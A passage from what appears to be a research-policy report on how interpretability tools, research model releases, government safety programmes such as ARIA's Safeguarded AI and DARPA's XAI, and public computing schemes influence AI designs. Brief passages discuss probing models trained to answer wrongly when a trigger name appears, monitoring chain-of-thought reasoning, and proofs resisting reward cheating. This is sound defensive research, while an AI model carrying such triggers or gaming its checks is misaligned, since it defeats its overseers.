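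Someone who studies a different design may therefore have to build or repair the tools first, and will then have few earlier results for comparison. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), only 1.5% of publications on large general-purpose models deal with toolkits or infrastructure, so a single good tool can have a lot of influence. Its developers can choose to support a wider range of designs. For example, NNsight, a rival to TransformerLens, works with custom neural networks as well as standard ones.

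### Releases made for research

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models in 2023 to help people study how language models develop during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They used public text, presented it to every model in the same order, and saved 154 snapshots of each model. None of the six older model families they reviewed offered more than 30 snapshots.

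The snapshots made new kinds of study possible. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that the larger models did not begin to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training text until after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through. The researchers could not have learned when this began from the finished models alone. Safety was not the main motive, since the other case studies concerned gender bias and memorisation, but safety researchers could use the models in the same way.

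Pythia's total use is hard to count. Dong and colleagues found 1,274 papers that used an open-weight model with about a billion parameters, and listed Pythia and Llama 3.2 as the leading families of that size. Pythia has also become a standard of comparison, as in Open Philanthropy's call for more transparent architectures.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope had a more explicit safety purpose. It is a collection of sparse autoencoders, a type of network commonly used for dictionary learning. Training a full set costs too much for most researchers outside industry. DeepMind trained them for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third, and released them for free to make "more ambitious safety and interpretability research easier" (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024, *Gemma Scope*).

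The successor covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and focuses more on models trained for chat. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is one of the papers that build on it. However, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also says that the team has lowered the priority of fundamental research on such tools. Outsiders who treat the release as a default may keep using a method after Google DeepMind has partly moved away from it.

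In May 2025 Anthropic released its circuit-tracing method, which produces a graph of some of the steps that led a model to a particular output. Anthropic said in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that it wanted anyone to be able to build on its research. The software runs on popular open-weight models, and people can explore the graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Lin's *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (2025) reports that by August, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations had written a joint review of the method. In 2026 Neuronpedia reported that the software also supported components trained by researchers at Meta. This evidence is limited, but it shows adoption by organisations that could have built their own tools.

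OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, also from 2025, are a less clear case. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents them mainly as models for building agents. But unlike OpenAI's closed models, they show their full chain of thought, which the company generally tries not to score in training. That makes them useful for studying whether an overseer can rely on a model's written reasoning, though developers can still shape that reasoning by training a model to imitate selected examples.

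### What researchers mostly use

Far more researchers use general-purpose models than anything made for safety. Dong and colleagues found 22,883 papers that used an open-weight model. Of these, 66% used one from Meta, 38% one from Alibaba, 23% one from Mistral, 19% one from Google and 17% one from DeepSeek. Many papers used several. The typical model was small, with a median size of 8 billion parameters.

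These totals cover several years, so they favour Meta's Llama models, which became popular early. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, gives yearly figures for 157,446 papers from all the sciences. Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models, where the choice says more about what researchers prefer, from those that use several, often to compare them. In the first half of 2026 the shares were:

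| Open-weight family | Developer | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Among papers that use several families, Llama's share was 58.7% in 2024, so a default model family can lose ground within two years. Chinese models now account for 60.5% of the open-weight choices in papers that use only one family, partly because of who writes the papers. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of such papers with authors at Chinese institutions use a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Dunivin attributes the recent growth in open-weight use to the arrival of good Chinese models rather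 than to a general commitment to openness.

Downloads show the same shift. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times in total and American models 723 million times. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Llama. Hugging Face (2026), which hosts most of these models, reports the same reversal.

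Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap between that figure and Lambert and Brand's, and the two counts probably include different models. Downloads are also a poor measure of research, because automated software tests may download the same small model repeatedly and a large company may download a model once and use it for years.

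### Safety researchers' defaults are different

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Dunivin counted safety papers separately. The closest count is in *NNsight and NDIF*, where Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. They recorded the largest open-weight model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. More capable open models were available for much of this time, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering difficulties were part of the reason. In response, they built NNsight and a shared computing service that lets researchers run experiments on very large models without hosting them.

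The survey is old, and easier tools may have narrowed the gap, but it suggests that interpretability researchers don't simply use the best or most popular open model.

Gemma has never been a leading choice in science as a whole, but *MIB* included Gemma 2 2B among its four models in April 2025, eight months after Gemma Scope came out. *MIB* also included a small Qwen 2.5 model, noting that it performed well for its size but that interpretability researchers had not yet studied it extensively. By then Qwen was already the most common starting point for people who adapted open models. Gemma Scope's ready-made autoencoders for every layer probably helped Gemma become standard material for interpretability, but Gemma 2 was also a capable model of a convenient size, which may explain part of its use.

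Pythia's influence is easier to establish. Without it, researchers would still have had plenty of small transformers, including GPT-2, but they would have found it much harder to study how a model's abilities emerge in training. TransformerLens probably did less to make new research possible, since a competent programmer could write the same experiments without it. It saved time, which matters most to students and independent researchers.

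### A test with state-space models

If tools determine what researchers study, building tools for a different architecture should lead to more research on it. State-space models are a good test case. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. A state-space model such as Mamba instead updates a fixed-size internal state with each token. Mamba appeared in 2023 and performed about as well as transformers of the same size.

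Researchers began to adapt their methods within months. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) rewrote Mamba's calculations as attention, so that methods designed for transformers could work on them. It describes the result as the first set of tools for interpreting Mamba.

A month later, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three existing techniques on Mamba and a similar design, RWKV. The first was steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state to encourage or discourage some behaviour. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba, against 20 in a comparable transformer. The second, reading off the model's prediction of the next word at each layer, also worked. The third used simple probes on models trained to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question.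 The probes could still often find the right answer in the models' internal states.

Circuit methods also worked on Mamba. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to lunch, and Ben gave a coffee to". They found that most of the computation that picks "Anna" passes through layer 39. The same project produced *Mamba Lens*, a port of TransformerLens by Phylliida. Someone built this tool because they wanted to study Mamba, so in this case the tool didn't attract the research.

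Later work includes *LaTIM* (2025), which measures how tokens affect each other in Mamba, and *WriteSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to recurrent states. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies them to diffusion language models. But this work has remained a sideline. A November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues), found that the field's main methods and best-known studies still dealt almost entirely with transformers.

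The most likely explanation is that researchers want to understand the models that companies use. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* justifies building a new tool on the grounds that a growing number of frontier models mix Mamba layers with attention. TransformerLens's maintainers say they will extend their standard checks to state-space models if such hybrids become a priority, or if a user asks.

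The test isn't conclusive, because the alternatives have never had equally good tools. TransformerLens added Mamba only recently and still labels the support experimental. Findings may also transfer less well than methods do. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared circuits in Mamba and a transformer and scored their activity as fairly similar (0.78) but their function as quite different (0.23). If that holds more widely, a new architecture needs its own body of research as well as converted tools.

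### Did any of this change what companies build?

*LaTIM* says that interpretability techniques "played a key role in the widespread adoption of transformers". The dates make this hard to believe. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI had used it for GPT-3 by 2020. TransformerLens came out in 2022, Pythia in 2023 and Gemma Scope in 2024. At most, these releases could have helped transformers stay dominant.

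Mixture-of-experts models are evidence against even that. Barez and colleagues explain why they are harder to analyse. Researchers often change an internal state and watch what happens to the output. In a mixture of experts, the change may also alter which experts the later layers select, so the researcher can't easily tell the direct effect from the effect of the new selection. Some models have 256 or more experts in a layer, which leaves a huge number of possible paths to search. Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI adopted the design anyway, which suggests that ease of study doesn't matter much to developers.

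Tools have also tended to move from companies to outside researchers. TransformerLens uses ideas copied from Anthropic's internal software, and Gemma Scope and circuit tracing came from company laboratories. Outsiders therefore study companies' designs with methods that companies developed. This may well improve safety research, but it gives outsiders little influence over the next architecture.

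Pythia followed the dominant design on purpose, and a sceptic could say that research releases in general do the same. Biderman and colleagues largely copied GPT-3's architecture and stayed close to common practice because they wanted a baseline for research on models like those in use. They made at least one choice to help interpretability, giving the model separate tables for input and output words. Nothing suggests that any company changed its models as a result. Even when researchers moved from Llama to Qwen 2.5, they were still using a transformer.

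This objection seriously weakens the claim about companies but has little effect on the claim about researchers. A release that copies the winning design can still determine which of that design's features people study, and for how long. It may also hold research back. Companies have moved on to mixtures of experts and hybrids, but GPT-2 and small models without experts remain convenient to study, so researchers can end up knowing most about designs that matter less each year.

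A release could have more effect on the choice of paradigm if it came before it was clear which one would win. In the six-company model, open tools help by making a safer design cheaper to adopt, and the tools need not cost much. Barez and colleagues note that training one advanced set of circuit-tracing components for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. At roughly $2 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost about $10,000. A funder could easily pay that to build tools for a promising new design, but only after someone had trained a capable model of that design and released its weights.

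## Programme records: government research missions for safer AI designs

Philanthropists and toolmakers mostly work with AI designs that already exist. A government can also pay for a design that exists only on paper, as Japan did with the Fifth Generation project and the US did with Strategic Computing. Those programmes served industry and the military, but several later ones have tried to make AI safer, or at least easier to explain and check. The most ambitious is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024. ARIA has since dropped the part most likely to change how companies build AI, and has publicly explained why.

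### A proof before deployment

David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that passing a safety test gives little confidence about how a model will answer questions the testers didn't ask, or what it will do once a user has built it into a larger system. Expert attackers can find more problems, but they can't try everything. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every situation in a defined set, even an infinite one, and put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

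Existing frontier models would do much of the work, in roughly this order:

1. AI models of about human-level ability help experts write a mathematical model of the place where a new AI system will operate, such as an electricity grid.
2. People and AI models write a safety specification in the same language. It defines harm and sets the highest acceptable probability of it. People review every change to the world model and the specification.
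3. A training process turns a powerful model into a neural network whose behaviour is easier to prove things about, for example by removing connections or by training a smaller network to imitate it.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that this network, operating in the modelled world, meets the specification.
5. A simple program checks the proof, and people deploy the network only if the proof is valid.

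Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a faulty proof fails the check. One sample specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

The plan would keep the transformer. The gatekeeper would start from whatever frontier models companies had already trained, and the third step would add a new final stage of training. A company that adopted the whole plan would still be building a different kind of AI, because it would have to prefer networks it could prove properties of.

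Dalrymple also theorised that countries might agree to this if systems with guarantees could end the period of greatest danger within 15 years and meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would. On some plausible assumptions, each country would then do better by using only these systems, as long as the others did the same. This resembles the coordination problem between the six companies described earlier, with a time limit added.

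### A refrigerator and a hospital

A refrigerator for vaccines has to stay between 2 and 8 °C. Suppose that heat leaking in warms it by 0.1 to 0.3 degrees a minute, and that the compressor cools it by 0.5 degrees a minute. If the temperature now is *T*, then a minute later it is

*T* + *w* − 0.5*u*

where *w* is between 0.1 and 0.3, and *u* is 1 if the compressor is on and 0 if it's off. This formula is the world model, and the specification is that the temperature never leaves the range. Every minute, a neural network decides whether to run the compressor.

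The proof has to show that the network always turns the compressor on above 7.7 degrees, because otherwise the temperature could pass 8 within a minute. It also has to show that the network always leaves the compressor off below 2.4 degrees, because cooling could take the temperature below 2. Between those thresholds, both choices are safe for the next minute. So if the temperature starts between 2 and 8 degrees, a network with both properties will keep it there for the next minute, and the same argument applies to every later minute.

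Suppose the network is so small that it just calculates 2*T* − 10 and turns the compressor on when the result is positive. Between 7.7 and 8 degrees the result is between 5.4 and 6, and between 2 and 2.4 degrees it is between −6 and −5.2, so the network passes. This calculation covers every temperature in those ranges, while testing a thousand temperatures would have left gaps. Software can calculate upper and lower limits for each layer of a larger network in a similar way. The limits tend to get looser with every layer, which is one reason it is hard to prove anything useful about a very large network.

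Dalrymple also considered a version that avoids this difficulty. Software checks each action just before the AI takes it, and a simple backup controller takes over if the action might leave the backup unable to recover. For example, an ordinary thermostat could control the refrigerator above 7.7 and below 2.4 degrees, and between those temperatures the AI could run the compressor when electricity was cheap. Nobody would need to prove anything about the AI, which could be a transformer of any size. This makes a guarantee much easier to get, but it also removes the reason to build the AI differently.

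Suppose someone leaves the door open and the refrigerator warms by 0.8 degrees a minute, too fast for the compressor to keep up. The proof is still valid, but only for a refrigerator with its door shut. A better world model would include open doors, and the guarantee would become a probability. To keep the chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 over a year, the average chance in any one minute would have to be below about 1 in 5 billion. Nobody can measure a chance that small by watching the door, so the guarantee would depend on assumptions about how people behave.

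The world model and the specification are far harder to write in an open setting. For an AI agent that reads a hospital's email and orders its vaccines, the world model has to cover suppliers, staff and anyone who might send a deceptive message. Harm could mean a late delivery or a leaked medical record, and it may be unclear what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Better AI can speed up the search for a proof but can't settle what the hospital should count as harm.

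Dalrymple therefore looked for early applications that scientists already understood and could measure and predict. Electricity grids and mobile networks were good candidates. A general-purpose assistant, the main product of frontier companies, would fail all three criteria. Nora Ammann, who later took over as programme director, expects this difficulty to matter more as AI makes proofs easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 replacement for Dalrymple's plan, she says trust will then rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully.

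### Where the £59 million was to go

The programme has £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple divided it into three parts, each meant to answer a common objection to the idea.

| Part | Objection | Original plan | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Theory projects, then software and interfaces | Continuing, with more money |
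| Machine learning | An AI that provably met a specification couldn't compete | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | Small projects in many industries, then full demonstrations | Demonstrations dropped, cybersecurity projects added |

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, mostly to develop mathematical languages for describing systems and their risks. By August 2026, it listed 15 of them as active and seven as closed, though a closed project may simply have finished. It offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the software and interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. By April 2025, it had also funded nine applications teams. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the two that Oxford researchers led.

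The machine-learning part was to run from the start of 2026 to the end of the programme. Its work would have been secret, because Dalrymple expected that a good method for making AI follow arbitrary specifications would also help people misuse it.

### Two cancellations

ARIA stopped the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. It had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. Dalrymple had told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

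ARIA next cut back the applications part of the programme. It let the existing projects finish but cancelled the next round, which would have funded demonstrations in areas such as energy and clinical trials. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. This depended on the possibility that companies would not make the riskiest models openly available, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says events have ruled out. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to be reached in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

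The explanation for the first cancellation is only partly convincing. Companies have commercial reasons to build models that can write proofs, so ARIA could reasonably expect that ability to arrive without its help. But companies have much less reason to build models that are easy to prove things about. General progress in AI might make such models easier to train, but developers would still need a reason to build them. ARIA also cancelled the work that would have tested the objections about competitiveness and demand, so those objections are about as strong as they were in 2024.

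The programme that remains uses AI to check other things, mainly software. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. It had originally planned to spend £20 million on three to six teams. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks what they build. According to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the short sprints let the teams keep adjusting their ambitions. This is sensible because AI progress has already overtaken the programme once.

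This work has a good precedent. In the 2010s Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led a programme called HACMS at DARPA, the agency behind Strategic Computing. HACMS researchers proved properties of important software components, which then withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, and AI could remove much of that effort.

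Companies are already doing this themselves. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic worked with a firm called Theorem to have Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This supports Dalrymple's forecast that the necessary abilities would arrive by default. It also weakens the case that ARIA's new projects depend on public money, although ARIA can pay for work on software that no company has a reason to fix.

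The programme could still affect frontier models through their training. ARIA will release its tools for anyone to use, and Dalrymple hoped that companies would train models with them. A proof has to cover every case, so earning a high score by cheating would be much harder than with software tests. Using proofs this way would change the training method, one of the four choices that define an AI paradigm. By early December 2026, however, no leading company appeared to have said that it used ARIA's tools in training. Companies could also adopt the general idea without ARIA, as Google DeepMind had trained AlphaProof against an existing proof checker before ARIA had any tools to offer.

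### DARPA's explainable and assured designs

DARPA had tried to change AI designs earlier, for a different reason: soldiers and analysts had to decide when to rely on systems that couldn't explain themselves. Its Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to produce systems that users could understand, trust and manage (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*).

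*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) introduced DARPA's plan to possible applicants. Its three parts were explainable models, interfaces that presented explanations, and research on the psychology of explanation. For the first part, researchers could change how deep networks learned so that their internal features made more sense to people, use models with a more structured form, or leave a model unchanged and build a simpler one to explain its behaviour.

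The teams worked on classifying events in images, video and other data, and on controlling an autonomous system in simulated missions. DARPA wanted to know whether an explanation helped a person use the system better and judge when to trust it. This is a demanding test, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. But it is a poor guide to alignment, because an explanation that helps an analyst spot a misidentified truck may not help anyone find out whether an agent is hiding its intentions.

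DARPA planned for the final product to be a library of software for building explainable systems, according to its call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*. DARPA's contractors released a public toolkit, but it had no visible effect on the design of frontier language models. Companies scaled up ordinary transformers during the same years.

The programme's more lasting influence may have come through the researchers it funded. It helped pay for David Bau's early work at MIT on what individual units in image-generating networks do. He later set up an interpretability group at Northeastern University and helped create NNsight. But Bau might well have found other funding, and NNsight has affected how outsiders study AI more than how companies build it.

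DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR) is built around a more specific design, which combines neural networks with rule-based symbolic reasoning. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* quotes Alvaro Velasquez, then the programme's manager, calling this combination the key to trustworthy autonomous systems. Rules are easier to inspect and prove things about than millions of learned weights. DARPA planned to test the resulting systems on reconnaissance missions in crowded urban areas, where they would have to identify people and vehicles without human help.

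Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), citing Pentagon documents, puts ANSR's budget at $9.62 million in the 2023 financial year, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. These figures add up to $46.6 million. The drop in 2026 may only mean that the programme was nearing its planned end. One research institute received $5.4 million of this, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*.

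Frontier companies now connect language models to symbolic tools such as proof checkers, but there is no public evidence that they got the idea from ANSR. They also integrate the models and tools less closely than DARPA had in mind. Attaching a proof checker to a transformer does not in itself make the transformer easier to understand.

DARPA continued the approach in 2026, when it invited proposals for CLARA, another programme for high-assurance AI. Granted AI (2026), a service for grant seekers, reports that all CLARA software must be open source under a licence that suits commercial users. That removes one obstacle to adoption, but companies will still need a reason to use the software.

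More money for new designs would not necessarily have produced a different result. In 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a $2 billion campaign meant partly to develop the next generation of AI algorithms. The next generation turned out to be larger transformers, which companies paid for. The campaign funded many projects with many aims, though, so it doesn't show what $2 billion could do for one safer design.

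### Paying for safety without choosing a design

Other governments let the researchers they fund choose the design. The US National Science Foundation started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to define what safety meant for a whole system and provide mathematical or experimental evidence that the system met that definition even in unusual conditions. The foundation excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary task. This rule is a practical way to try to avoid speeding up AI in general, which was one of Nielsen's worries about safety research.

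The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, partly through a contribution from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects, in subjects as varied as theoretical computer science, economics and interpretability. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This money, about twice the whole Safeguarded AI budget, is for the institute in general, not just the Alignment Project.

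An open call is less likely than a mission to spend years on the wrong design, but also less likely to produce a new one. A single grant seldom pays for more than a small team, and researchers who want quick results usually study transformers. The Alignment Project's theoretical work might apply to any design, and its researchers have a better chance of being heard at AI companies because some of those companies contribute to the project. No leading developer appears to have attributed a design or training decision to either fund, but this is weak evidence about the Alignment Project's influence because its first grants are less than a year old.

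Safeguarded AI, ANSR, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the Alignment Project total roughly $180 million over several years. In 2025, OpenAI spent that much on research and development every three and a half days.

### Insurance, and smaller markets

Defenders of these programmes can fairly object that adoption in frontier models is the wrong test. A government might want an alternative as insurance in case today's designs prove impossible to control, and this insurance is inexpensive and can be worth buying even if it is never needed. If, purely for illustration, having an alternative in those circumstances were worth £100 billion, a £59 million programme would be worthwhile if it had about a 1 in 1,700 chance of providing one.

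This calculation would justify almost any cheap project, so a government still has to ask whether the same money would reduce the danger more if it paid for better monitoring of the models that companies already have. To be useful as insurance, the research also has to produce a working system, or at least a method that a company could adopt quickly, and ARIA cancelled its attempt to develop one. The mathematical languages and proof tools would still save time in an emergency, but someone would have to start the machine learning almost from scratch.

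A better defence is that proofs are useful in specialised systems, whatever happens at the frontier. A water company doesn't need general-purpose AI to control its pumps, and a verified firewall protects it against attackers who use any kind of AI. The firewall is a defensive technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, and it can do a lot of good without affecting anyone's choice of AI design.

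Specialised uses could also affect that choice in the longer run, much as gamers paid for the development of the chips that neural networks later needed. Operators of power grids or medical supply chains might pay for AI with guarantees long before a frontier company would, and so support a verifiable design while it matured. That would require some of them to put such a system into use. One of ARIA's original applications teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and is now building tools with industrial partners. The cancelled round of demonstrations would have been the obvious next step for a team like this, but ARIA says it is considering extensions for a small number of the teams that have made exceptional progress.

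## Surveys and allocation records: computing power for academics and safety teams

Governments can also support AI research by giving researchers time on large computers and letting them decide what to run. University researchers have far less computing power than AI companies. If this shortage stops them from testing alternatives to the transformer, public computers might help change the AI paradigm. But researchers might just use these computers for more work on transformers.

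### Why one small test isn't enough

A company about to spend $100 million on a training run needs to know how a design performs at that size, because results from a small test may not hold at larger sizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new design matches the quality of a transformer trained with 10^20 operations while using only 60% as much computation, but needs 75% as much at 10^21 and 94% at 10^22. If the ratio keeps growing by a quarter with every tenfold increase, the new design needs more computation than the transformer before 10^23, and 2.3 times as much at 10^26.

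Safety properties also need to be tested at different model sizes. Anthropic's softmax linear units made many more neurons interpretable in models of up to 40 layers, but the gain was much smaller at 64 layers.

Researchers estimate the cost of a training run with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a neural network takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This estimate leaves out part of the computation in attention. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate includes only the parameters used for each token.

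The "Gateway" route of the UK's public scheme offers each project up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months, according to a copy of the call on Startup Networks. (One GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.) At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the figure used earlier for an Nvidia H100 chip, the full allocation comes to 1.4 × 10^22 operations. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the compute 120 times the square of the number of parameters. The full allocation could therefore train a model with about 11 billion parameters.

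| Computing time | H100-hours | Operations | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100s for a week | 672 | 9.7 × 10^20 | 2.8 billion | 57 billion |
| Largest Gateway allocation | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 11 billion | 220 billion |
| One million H100-hours | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 110 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 69 million | 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion |

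An 11-billion-parameter model is a respectable size, but training one model doesn't show how a design scales. In the invented example, testing both designs at 10^20 and 10^21 operations would use about 2.2 × 10^21. The remaining 1.2 × 10^22 wouldn't be enough to test both at 10^22, and even that is below the scale at which the new design starts to do worse than the other. Failed runs, which tend to be common with new designs, would use up more of the allocation.

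### What academics can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of academic computing power. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions responded to invitations made through Twitter, word of mouth and academic Slack channels over three weeks in April 2024. About 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use them for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chips. Most (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't link several machines for one job.

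This is a small sample of volunteers, and people frustrated by their computers may have been more likely to answer. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* gives some support from a different kind of evidence. It found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models also used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Counting chips understates the gap between universities and companies, since company chips are usually faster. Industry dominated the top of the range when computing power was measured in operations per second.

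Khandelwal and colleagues also timed a few training steps on this hardware with different software settings and extrapolated to a whole run. With the best settings, four A100 chips could reproduce Pythia's one-billion-parameter model in 18 days, using less than half the chip-time of the original run. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take eight H100s 32 days, or about 6,100 GPU-hours, which is somewhat less than the six-times rule gives at the speed assumed above. A real run would also lose time to crashes and waiting in queues.

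Mamba, the alternative architecture in their tests, was slower to train. On eight H100s, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model would take 37 days, compared with 15 for a Pythia transformer of the same size. They followed each model's original training recipe, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. Still, an academic with a fixed number of GPU-hours could run fewer experiments with Mamba than with a transformer.

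Khandelwal and colleagues argue that limited computing power leads the field to settle on designs too soon. Their example is CLIP, an influential model from 2021 that connects images and text. Researchers at first credited its success mainly to its training objective, but controlled experiments three years after CLIP showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Universities might have run these experiments sooner if more of them could have afforded to train such models. The argument is plausible, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

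Most of the newer figures concern industry's side of the gap. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. It also reports that the training compute of notable models has doubled roughly every five months. At that rate, the gap between those models' training compute and the computing power of a researcher who keeps the same hardware grows about fivefold every year. The figures the paper cites for academics' computing power, however, match those from Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, which is now more than two and a half years old.

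More computing power doesn't necessarily make research influential, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which studied papers at leading language-processing conferences. But both this study and the earlier one on computing resources measure influence by academic standards such as citations, and a paper can be cited thousands of times without any company adopting its design.

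### The American scheme

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with computers that government agencies and companies already own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's initial capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. Meta alone intended to have more than 350,000 by the end of 2024. CSET also estimated that all the computing time allocated to AI projects would amount to roughly 3.2 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at full speed, which is about 3% of a single training run of 10^26 operations.

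About 87% of the NAIRR pilot's initial capacity came from Summit, an ageing supercomputer that was due to close in October 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists systems that had 1,360 H100-class chips and about 900 A100s by January 2026, though not all of them are reserved for NAIRR. Cloud computing offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were paused. The cloud company Voltage Park had promised one million H100-hours, according to NSF. Split among 100 projects, that would give each one as much as the UK's largest Gateway allocation.

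Computing time goes to US-based researchers and teachers, including those at small institutions. The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, when NSF announced a permanent operations centre for it. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the centre will receive $35 million over five years. The centre won't buy any computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The scheme still had no permanent legal status, though MeriTalk reported that senators had reintroduced a bill to give it one.

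Safety was more prominent in the NAIRR Pilot at the start. The first call prioritized safe, secure and trustworthy AI over other topics, including work on interpretability and on assuring that models meet safety guarantees. By 2026 the pilot had six focus areas, and interpretability, security and trust shared one of them with AI methods for scientific discovery.

NSF doesn't appear to publish the share of computing time that goes to safety, or to designs other than large transformers. One university's awards give a rough idea. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) lists eight awards connected with the University of Utah. One is for detecting misalignment in language models, and another is for testing the robustness and bias of compressed ones. The rest include projects on medical diagnosis, simulation and AI education, and none is obviously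 an attempt to replace the transformer in general-purpose AI.

Some support for safety research can be used only on existing designs. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and social effects, according to NSF, and researchers can spend these only on OpenAI's models. But NAIRR also offers several kinds of chip that aren't GPUs. Someone whose design runs badly on GPUs could try it on one of these, which might reduce the handicap Hooker described in "The Hardware Lottery".

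### Britain, Europe and California

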